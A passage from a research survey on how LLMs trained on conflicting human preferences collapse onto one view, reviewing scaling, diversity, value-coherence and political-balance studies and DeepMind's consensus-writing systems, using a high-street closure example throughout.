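Larger LLaVA models collapse less before fine-tuning, but collapse hardly varies with size after full fine-tuning. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/219, which suggests the test had 219 questions. If so, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models differ by one answer. The largest LLaVA model belongs to a different generation from the other two, so size is not the only difference between them.

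The Qwen models are a better comparison because they belong to one family. Their collapse after fine-tuning falls from 0.65 to 0.40 as model size increases. The pattern is less regular in a third family, DeepSeek-VL2, where collapse is 0.58, 0.65 and 0.45 from the smallest model to the largest.

Changing the architecture with PrefMoE helped more than increasing model size. PrefMoE represents each person's preferences as a shared part plus a personal deviation, gives rare preferences extra weight in training, and sends each question through small add-on networks chosen for that question. With PrefMoE, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rate of 0.18, less than half that of the fully fine-tuned model ten times its size.

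The untrained 72-billion-parameter models did no better than chance on the test. In a second version, with ten turns of conversation before each question, one model scored 0.79, so at least 79% of the questions must involve a more popular item. A model that guessed at random would therefore score between 0.39 and 0.50. A model that always answered "no" would score 0, but PrefMoE did not reduce collapse merely by making models answer "no", since it also raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy on preference questions from 59% to 79%.

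This evidence concerns steerability, not training on contradictory preferences as defined here. Every question named the person, and the untrained and fully fine-tuned models also received a description of that person's preferences. Larger models may use such descriptions better, but the high street prompt does not include one.

### Predicting how people will answer

If larger models store more viewpoints, they should be better at predicting how opinion divides. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this with 45 models and 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices. Each model predicted what share of a group chose each option. The score compares the model's prediction Q with the human shares P and with a uniform guess U:

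$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and equal shares for every option score 0. If the true split is 60/40, a prediction of 70/30 also scores 0, because it is as far from the truth as 50/50. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because otherwise nearly even splits would produce extreme scores.

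Scores generally rose with model size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. If the logarithmic trend from 3 to 32 billion had continued, the increase to 72 billion would have added about 12 points instead of 4. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. It dates from early 2025, so current models may do better.

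More reasoning made little difference. Setting o4-mini to high reasoning effort instead of low raised its score from 27.8 to 29.0, while letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. Asking for a chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by about 0.3. Across eight models, scores correlated closely with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), but much less with results in competition mathematics (r = 0.48). This fits the idea that larger models do better because they know more about what people think.

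Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, which had no post-training, with fine-tuned versions of the same models. Fine-tuning added up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divided questions. The loss began at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale of disagreement where 1 is an even split. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. A 60/40 split corresponds to 0.97, well inside the range where fine-tuning did harm.

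Some of that pattern may come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the fine-tuned models to state percentages. The rise with size also covers both questions on which people agree and questions on which they disagree, so it does not establish that larger models are better on the divided ones. Berdoz and colleagues also got their best results from their largest model, but it came from a different family than the smaller ones.

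### Variety in repeated answers

A model may have learned that a minority view exists and still never express it. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for the best car of 2023. A classifier trained on human judgements then grouped answers that a user would find interchangeable. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten, and a utility score out of 10 that rewards quality and gives no credit for repeats.

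| Family | Parameters | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models in a family usually gave less varied answers, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama model gave more varied answers than the 70-billion one, and GPT-4o gave more varied answers than GPT-4o mini. The Llama models come from three releases, so their post-training may differ. The smallest Llama model had the most variety but the lowest utility in its family, which suggests that many of its distinct answers were poor.

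In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of size from that of post-training by comparing base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. The variety of the stories increased with size among base models but decreased with size among post-trained models. Asking post-trained models for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

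They attribute the decline to larger models fitting the fine-tuning data more closely, since those data cover a narrower range of content than the text a base model learns from. In their own training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. When they restricted the topics in the training stories, the model's stories also covered a narrower range of topics.

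This supports the worry about scale when the training data leave out minority views. It also suggests that data containing both views might preserve both under supervised fine-tuning, though not under RLHF with a small λ.

Springer and colleagues also trained three models and fine-tuned them on the same data, which allows a more controlled comparison. The table gives the entropy of the story features. Higher entropy means more variety.

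| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss of variety | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

The two larger models lost more variety than the smallest, but the loss did not grow steadily with size, and the range of sizes is narrow. In a remedy that resembles GDPO's belief token, the model learns during pretraining to write short tags, such as a topic or a location, before the text they describe. Fine-tuning then teaches it to write answers that match given tags, but not which tags to choose. At 2.5 billion parameters, this recovered about 85% of the lost variety, so a larger model need not lose as much as it does under ordinary fine-tuning.

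Prompting can also recover some of the variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each kind of request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a range of answers. On creative writing, the gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

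That trend rests on two pairs of models whose sizes are not public. Larger models may also gain more diversity partly because they have lost more, as Springer and colleagues' results would suggest. *Verbalized Sampling* reports how much diversity one 70-billion-parameter model lost in post-training. When researchers asked for one poem at a time, the diversity of its poems was 45% before post-training and 11% after DPO. Asking for a distribution of poems raised it to about 30%.

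Asking for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does, may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered simple questions with many correct answers. When asked for all the answers they could think of, both models covered about 67% of the correct ones within their first 20 answers. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, GPT-4o covered 56% and the Llama model 60%. The larger model had no clear advantage with either prompt, though such questions may be too easy to reveal one.

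On the high street prompt, asking for several answers might bring back the minority's recommendation, which would amount to listing. None of these measures would reward a synthesis, because a model that wrote the same excellent timed closure ten times would count as giving one distinct answer, just like a model that recommended full closure ten times.

### One ranking for every choice

Larger models might also answer more uniformly because their own preferences are more settled. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility scale could account for their choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale.

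Newer models give similar results on this kind of test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the others with 94% accuracy on average. Accuracy was 93.6% for the small Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a stated preference may not guide what a model does.

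*Incoherent Values?* (2026) challenges the claim of coherence with a harder test. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder. For "a human is happy for ten minutes", the versions ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The models then compared each version with the same unrelated alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. A coherent model should not choose a better version over the alternative less often than a worse one, but this held for only 59.5% of the ladders on average.

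Some of these failures may be due to chance. In the published example, each rung had 20 trials. If a model were equally likely to choose either option at each of two neighbouring rungs, the better rung would be chosen less often than the worse one about 44% of the time, which a strict test would count as incoherence.

In *Incoherent Values?*, larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 mini scored 74% and 54%, presumably with and without reasoning, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 59% and 41%. Reasoning generally increased coherence, but post-training seems to have mattered more. The base version of GLM-4.5 was consistent on 10% of the ladders, compared with 71% and 80% for the post-trained version.

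Other critics question different parts of the claim. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment the person would need to swap one item for the other. They concluded that no single utility function accounts for the models' judgements. The models could still rank items consistently while being inconsistent about how far apart they are in value. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that earlier checks changed only incidental features of the prompt, such as the order of the options, and argue that a model's preferences can change with the context of use.

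If a larger model did have one stable ranking, it would be more likely to collapse than to mix. A model that ranks closing the high street above keeping it open, and always acts on that ranking, recommends closure every time. A single utility scale can still produce a 60/40 mixture if choices are as noisy as in the Bradley-Terry model, but then nobody could predict individual choices correctly more than 60% of the time. If the 94% above refers to individual choices rather than the most common choice over repeated trials, those models mixed very little.

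However, a stable ranking would not rule out a synthesis. Suppose a model gives clean air a weight of 6 and access to shops a weight of 4. Full closure provides all of the clean air and none of the access, so it scores 6. An open street does the reverse and scores 4. A timed closure that provides 80% of each scores 8, so the model prefers it to both, even though it always prefers full closure to an open street. The timed closure beats full closure as long as access has more than a quarter of the weight of clean air. Below that, full closure scores higher, and a more coherent model would reject the compromise more reliably.

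Incoherence could make a synthesis harder to find. To improve a timed closure, a model has to compare four-hour, six-hour and eight-hour versions with a fixed alternative such as full closure, and the ladders revealed problems with this kind of comparison. A model might correctly judge that six hours suits shopkeepers better than eight, but rate the eight-hour version higher for them when comparing each with full closure, and so could make its compromise worse.

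### The missing scaling experiment

No known study has trained models of increasing size on the same contradictory preferences and scored whether they write a synthesis. Each comparison above covers part of this, such as steerability, prediction or variety, and most use models that differ in training as well as size.

A direct test would start with a few hundred prompts on which people have lasting disagreements. For each prompt, annotators from both camps would each rank answer A, answer B and several possible compromises, so that the researchers could distinguish a compromise that everyone accepts from the favourite of a third faction. One training set would contain only the comparisons between A and B, and a second would also include the compromises.

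The researchers would then train at least five sizes of one model family, from about 1 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. All sizes would use the same pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning and λ. In the main runs, a single reward model would score the outputs of every model, so that a better reward model isn't mistaken for a better language model. Further runs could increase the size of the reward model too. Since larger models may learn faster, the researchers would compare the sizes at equal distances from their reference models as well as at the end of training. They would repeat each run several times to measure the effect of chance.

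Before and after training, each model would answer new prompts 100 times without further instructions and 100 times with a request for a compromise. The researchers would classify the answers as A, B, a vague average, a list or a possible synthesis. Members of both camps would then judge whether each possible synthesis qualifies, without knowing which model wrote it.

If larger models wrote more compromises without being asked, even after training on A and B alone, scale alone would help. If they did so only when the votes included compromises, developers would still need to collect the right comparisons. Larger models might also write better compromises on request but recommend closure more often by default. Scale would then have improved their ability to reconcile the two camps but made preference collapse worse.

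## How released assistants answer contested questions

Companies have already trained very large models on many people's preferences and released them as assistants. Their answers to contested questions show what such training produces, but not how much of the result is due to size, reasoning or deliberate policy. A new reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in size and training data as well, and its developer may have instructed it to present both sides. Any of these could explain a balanced answer about closing the high street.

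### Less variety between answers, more within them

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after alignment, the post-training that turned it into a chat model. Each version answered 434 short questions on controversial topics five times. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 before alignment to 0.36 after, where 1 means that both answers use the same set of words. The answers also became about 11 times as long.

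GPT-4 then classified each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. GPT-4 also looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. Answers that contained a lot of this information tended to be unhelpful.

These results complicate the claim that alignment removes views. Suppose a base model recommends closing the high street in three answers out of five and keeping it open in the other two, while the aligned model gives the case for each option in all five. The answers no longer vary, but every user now reads the case for keeping it open. Counting distinct answers cannot distinguish this from collapse, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that entropy alone cannot show that a model covers the views people hold.

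The study covers only small, old models. Some of its questions have factual answers, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and presenting both sides is no improvement for those questions. Lake and colleagues also note that their method cannot detect views that the base model lacks.

They next tested whether the base model could already write such answers. They showed it the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended requests, the closest of the base model's five attempts had an average overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, compared with 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that alignment brings out behaviour the base model already has.

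The comparison favours the base model because it sets that model's best of five attempts against an average pair. The summary also supplied the terms of the compromise, which are the hard part. A model that can write up a timed closure from notes about delivery hours and permits might never produce those terms without the notes.

### Sameness across models and training stages

Alignment may also make different companies' assistants resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times per request, at settings that allow considerable randomness. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between pairs.

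The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. If one assistant omits a minority's view, another may therefore omit it too.

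The study gives strong evidence of repetition but weaker evidence of lost opinions. Two answers to the same request share a topic, which raises their similarity even when they disagree. Arguments for and against closing a street, for example, use many of the same words. The 100 requests also came from a collection that was 58% creative writing.

Its human ratings, from 25 people per example, bear more directly on contradictory preferences. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched these ratings less well when the raters' preferences differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. So the reward models used to train assistants may be least reliable on the prompts where people disagree.

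In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) located the loss of variety by testing Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, excluding chains of thought. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

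| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million chains of thought from two teacher models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then restored a little, so rewarding single correct answers does not explain most of this loss. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but performed much worse, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

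Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without a chain of thought, and variety stayed just as low because training had already narrowed the answers. However, the models had not learned to answer without one, and the test does not show what would happen to a model that learned to reason from more varied examples.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety. A classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among the Think version's answers, which was not true of the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think version was expressing several stances or being incoherent.

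Their results partly support Lake and colleagues. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The share of the loss that remained after removing wrong answers ranged from under 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. The same calculation is impossible for contested questions because they have no answer key.

### Do people find their own view in the answer?

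Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoided the problems of text similarity by asking people directly. They recruited 1,208 participants who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. For three of 60 questions, each participant wrote a short opinion, voted on other participants' opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their own view.

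An algorithm grouped people whose votes were similar. If a question has K groups and group k gives an answer an average rating of R̄ₖ, the answer's coverage is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\bar{R}_k \ge 4\big]$$

An answer that represents every group well scores 1. The table shows average coverage, adjusted for question difficulty. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini are the reasoning models.

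| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

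Every model left most viewpoints uncovered. Even the best answer from any of the eight, chosen separately for each viewpoint, would cover only 69%.

Reasoning made almost no difference overall. R1 covered more viewpoints than V3 on the political questions but fewer on the PRISM questions, and o4-mini differed from GPT-4.1 in the same way. There were only 15 political questions, so this pattern could easily be chance. R1's political advantage over V3 also disappears when larger groups count for more. In an earlier version with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini scored highest, so the ranking depends heavily on the questions.

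The results do not look like simple collapse onto the majority's view. When each group counts in proportion to its size, a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so they often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Larger groups tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.25). The majority among the people whose judgements trained these models may differ from the majority in this sample.

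The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings of newer ones. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores on the political questions gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Predicted scores for newer models therefore deserve little confidence.

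### Characters who hold both values

An assistant may also have to advise one person who is torn between two values. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 345 dilemmas from fields such as medicine and business. In one, a bank clerk mistakenly pays a customer $900 too much and will lose her job unless the bank takes the money back from the customer's account without consent. Each dilemma comes with descriptions of characters who hold different values, and the model must judge whether a character would find the action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

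The correct answer is "ambiguous" for characters who care equally about the two values, and "yes" or "no" for those who recognise both but prioritise one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Family | Equal values: smaller model | Equal values: larger model | Equal values: reasoning model | One value first: smaller model | One value first: larger model | One value first: reasoning model |
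|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43 | 38 | 37 | 69 | 92 | 94 |
| Llama | 52 | 52 | – | 54 | 83 | – |
| Mistral | 62 | 63 | – | 81 | 85 | – |
| GPT | 26 | 38 | 24 | 86 | 93 | 95 |
| Claude | 53 | 49 | 51 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 12 | – | – | 97 |

In all five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was better at recognising which value came first. Only GPT-4o clearly improved on its smaller counterpart when the values were equal. Larger models were also easier to steer towards a stated value.

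The reasoning models were the most accurate when one value outranked the other, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 did worse than random guessing when the values were equal. Lee and colleagues found that in unsuccessful reasoning chains, models often chose one side early and kept arguing for it. In the bank dilemma, Qwen3-32B wrote that the character would have to balance the two values and might see the withdrawal as a necessary evil, yet it answered "no".

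The prompt required every model to write out some reasoning, so this comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones reveals little about answering with no reasoning at all. The reasoning models also come from newer generations than the others in their families. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better than its predecessor on equal values, so training a model to reason does not necessarily make this problem worse.

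Even correctly answering "ambiguous" would not resolve the dilemma. A useful adviser might suggest calling the customer, explaining the mistake and asking for the money back, which could save the clerk's job without overriding the customer's consent.

### Tests of political balance

AI companies test their own assistants for balance. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% on its evaluation of political even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of prompts, the grader's identity or a margin of error for that result (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026).

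The site ran its own test with 36 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt with a counterpart from the opposite political side. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the two Claude models in the test as even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. The test also differs in design from Anthropic's, so it cannot confirm the 99% figure.

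In *Anti-Religious “Effective Altruism” Behind AI’s Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*, an opinion article hostile to the companies, Shellenberger writes that Anthropic had claimed 94% for an earlier model and OpenAI had claimed a 30% reduction in political bias. Both results are self-reported, and neither separates answers given with reasoning from answers given without it.

Even-handedness is also a stated goal of both companies. A developer can train a model towards it or require it in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. A high score may therefore result from these measures and be weak evidence of what the model learned from divided preferences.

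Mirror-image prompts measure whether an assistant treats the two sides alike, not how it answers a neutral question. The Washington Post tested the latter in June 2026. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the newspaper asked more than two dozen political questions, requested answers of 30 words, and had journalists classify the arguments. The table combines the results in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

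| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

All four were leading models at the time, yet the share of two-sided answers ranged from 17% to 93%, so large scale does not lead to one style of answer. The 30-word limit left little room for two arguments, but Gemini's answers almost always included both.

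One-sided answers do not always follow public opinion. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, though The Decoder points out that most Americans support it. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matches the public stance of Elon Musk, whose company makes it, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention. A company's choices can produce a one-sided answer that looks like preference collapse.

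Improvement on one test may not carry over to another. Meta said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and *POW* (2025) found that each successive Llama version, from 2 to 4, would argue for a wider range of political positions when asked. But in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick's ordinary answers covered slightly fewer viewpoints than Llama 3.3's, on both the political and the PRISM questions.

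Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with more neutral answers tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). An answer can seem neutral because it is too vague to represent any viewpoint. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

### A list and a compromise on gun laws

One political question in that study was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights.

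An assistant could list each side's views: "Supporters of stricter gun laws want fewer shootings and point to background checks. Opponents say that guns protect their families and that the Constitution guarantees the right to own them." It could also propose a compromise: "The law could require a background check for every sale, make the authorities decide within three days, and forbid them from keeping a register of owners."

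The list would count as "both" in the classification by Lake and colleagues and as two-sided in the newspaper's test. It would also get coverage credit for each group that recognised its own view in the list, so four of the six groups would give a score of 0.67. But the reader would still not know what law could satisfy both sides.

The compromise would probably score worse. People who want much stricter laws might prefer it to no new law but still say that it doesn't represent their view. If only the mixed-position group rated it highly, its coverage would be 0.17. The journalists might classify it as left-leaning because it begins with background checks. Mirror-image prompts would do little to elicit it, since each prompt comes from one side.

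Automated graders could make this worse. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,810 arguments about 100 controversial topics. The models overestimated the number of distinct opinions in a text and misjudged arguments that concede a point to the other side. A compromise usually contains such concessions, for example "although checks will delay some buyers". A grader might read that clause as an argument against background checks, or miss it and count the whole proposal as support for stricter laws.

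## Experiments that reward synthesis itself

Standard preference training favours a synthesis only when enough annotators choose it over their own side's answer. A developer could instead aim directly for answers that opposing people accept. Researchers at DeepMind built two systems with this aim, in 2022 and 2024. Two later experiments had related targets. One aimed to cover many views in a single answer, and the other to combine two required traits in a single sentence.

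### Predicting each person's reaction

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, worked with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and with 3,211 people in the UK, whom they sorted into small groups. The questions concerned public policy, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. For each question, the system went through five steps:

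1. Each member of the group wrote a short opinion.
2. The language model read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that person would agree. It did this for every person and every candidate.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score.
5. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each member rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

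The researchers collected data twice and retrained both models each time. They trained the writing model on statements that participants rated as well written, whether or not people agreed with them, so that it would keep producing a range of positions. They trained the reward model on pairs of ratings by the same person.

The welfare function is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

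where u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the function is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual score. The main experiments used the mean.

This reward model takes a person's opinion as an input, so the same statement can score high for a supporter of closing the high street and low for an opponent. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. The system keeps these individual scores separate until the fourth step. Suppose a group of three supporters and two opponents would rate three statements as follows.

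| Statement | Each supporter | Each opponent | Mean | Lowest | Head-to-head votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the street | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | Beats S and B, 3 to 2 |
| B: keep it open | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 | Loses to both |
| S: timed closure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Beats B, loses to A |

If the predictions are accurate, S has the highest welfare for every α ≥ 0. A simple vote selects A, because a supporter's slight preference for A over S counts as much as an opponent's strong preference for S over A.

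Bakker and colleagues left out pairs of ratings that differed by one point or less, which also helps S. In this example, that removes the supporters' preference for A over S and keeps the opponents' preference for S over A, so S would win all its remaining comparisons even under a single pooled reward. They still had to assume that different people's scores are comparable, which comparing one person's ratings with each other cannot establish.

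On about half of the questions, at least one member of the group disagreed with the others. In these cases, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement 40.8% of the time, compared with 33.8% for Chinchilla with only a prompt and 31.9% for the fine-tuned model without the selection step. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in unanimity is uncertain. The gain in average agreement is much clearer. In one experiment, groups rated the full system's statements above the prompted model's about 80% of the time.

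To check whether the system had simply learned to write agreeable prose, the researchers left some members' opinions out of the prompt without telling them. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less than the others did, but rated the writing about as highly. The system was therefore tailoring its statements to the particular people in the group.

Choosing by the lowest predicted score instead of the mean made no reliable difference, perhaps because choosing by the mean already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters.

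A published example shows that a winning statement need not be a compromise. Three of four people opposed a ban on smoking at home. The full system wrote that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home. The three opponents agreed, two of them strongly, and the supporter of the ban somewhat disagreed. The version without the selection step proposed a ban only where children are present, which looks more like a synthesis. All four people, including the supporter of the ban, rated that statement lower.

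### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this design into the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In experiments with 5,734 people, they added a second round in which participants privately criticised the winning statement and the system then wrote new candidates with these criticisms in its prompt.

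The selection step changed too. A reward model predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates, and the system used these rankings in a simulated election. It applied the Schulze method, which selects any candidate that beats every other one head to head. In the table above, that candidate is A. Pooled training can favour S when annotators choose noisily and S is above its break-even point, but the simulated election removes that noise by using each person's most likely ranking. If a plain recommendation to close the street were among the candidates, the system would select it. Any protection for the minority would have to come from the way the model writes the candidates and from the criticisms.

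The measurements fit this reading. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into embeddings and placed them on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. The statements revised after criticism gave them a weight of 0.36. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, they also preferred revisions that drew on their criticisms to revisions written without them, so they were not just rewarding their own extra effort.

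In the high street group, the first statement might recommend closure with some exemptions, and a revision might add delivery hours after a shopkeeper criticises it. But a statement that falls between two camps on a line could equally be a vague average or a list, and the embeddings cannot distinguish these from a synthesis.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write a statement for the other five. They trained these mediators and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Neither the machine nor the mediators had a criticism round. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more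 informative and better at capturing the majority's view, and found no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

Some of the agreement came from people changing their minds, which is different from finding a statement that satisfies two camps whose preferences stay fixed. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after the discussion. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. The majority gained members somewhat more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%).

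The team repeated the study with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Agreement rose again, and opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine topics. Opinion on Brexit did not move. The machine may work best on topics where people's preferences are less settled than the contradictory preferences that cause preference collapse.

In later commentary, CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational parts of deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and only seeks common ground among people who are already informed. If shopkeepers wrongly believed that a closure would ban all deliveries, the machine could write a compromise to solve a problem that does not exist.

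Both DeepMind systems also had an advantage over an ordinary assistant, because their prompts included everyone's opinions and a request for a statement on behalf of the group. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to close the high street usually provides neither. The experiments therefore show that a model can write a synthesis on request, but not whether it would offer one unasked.

### A reward for covering many views

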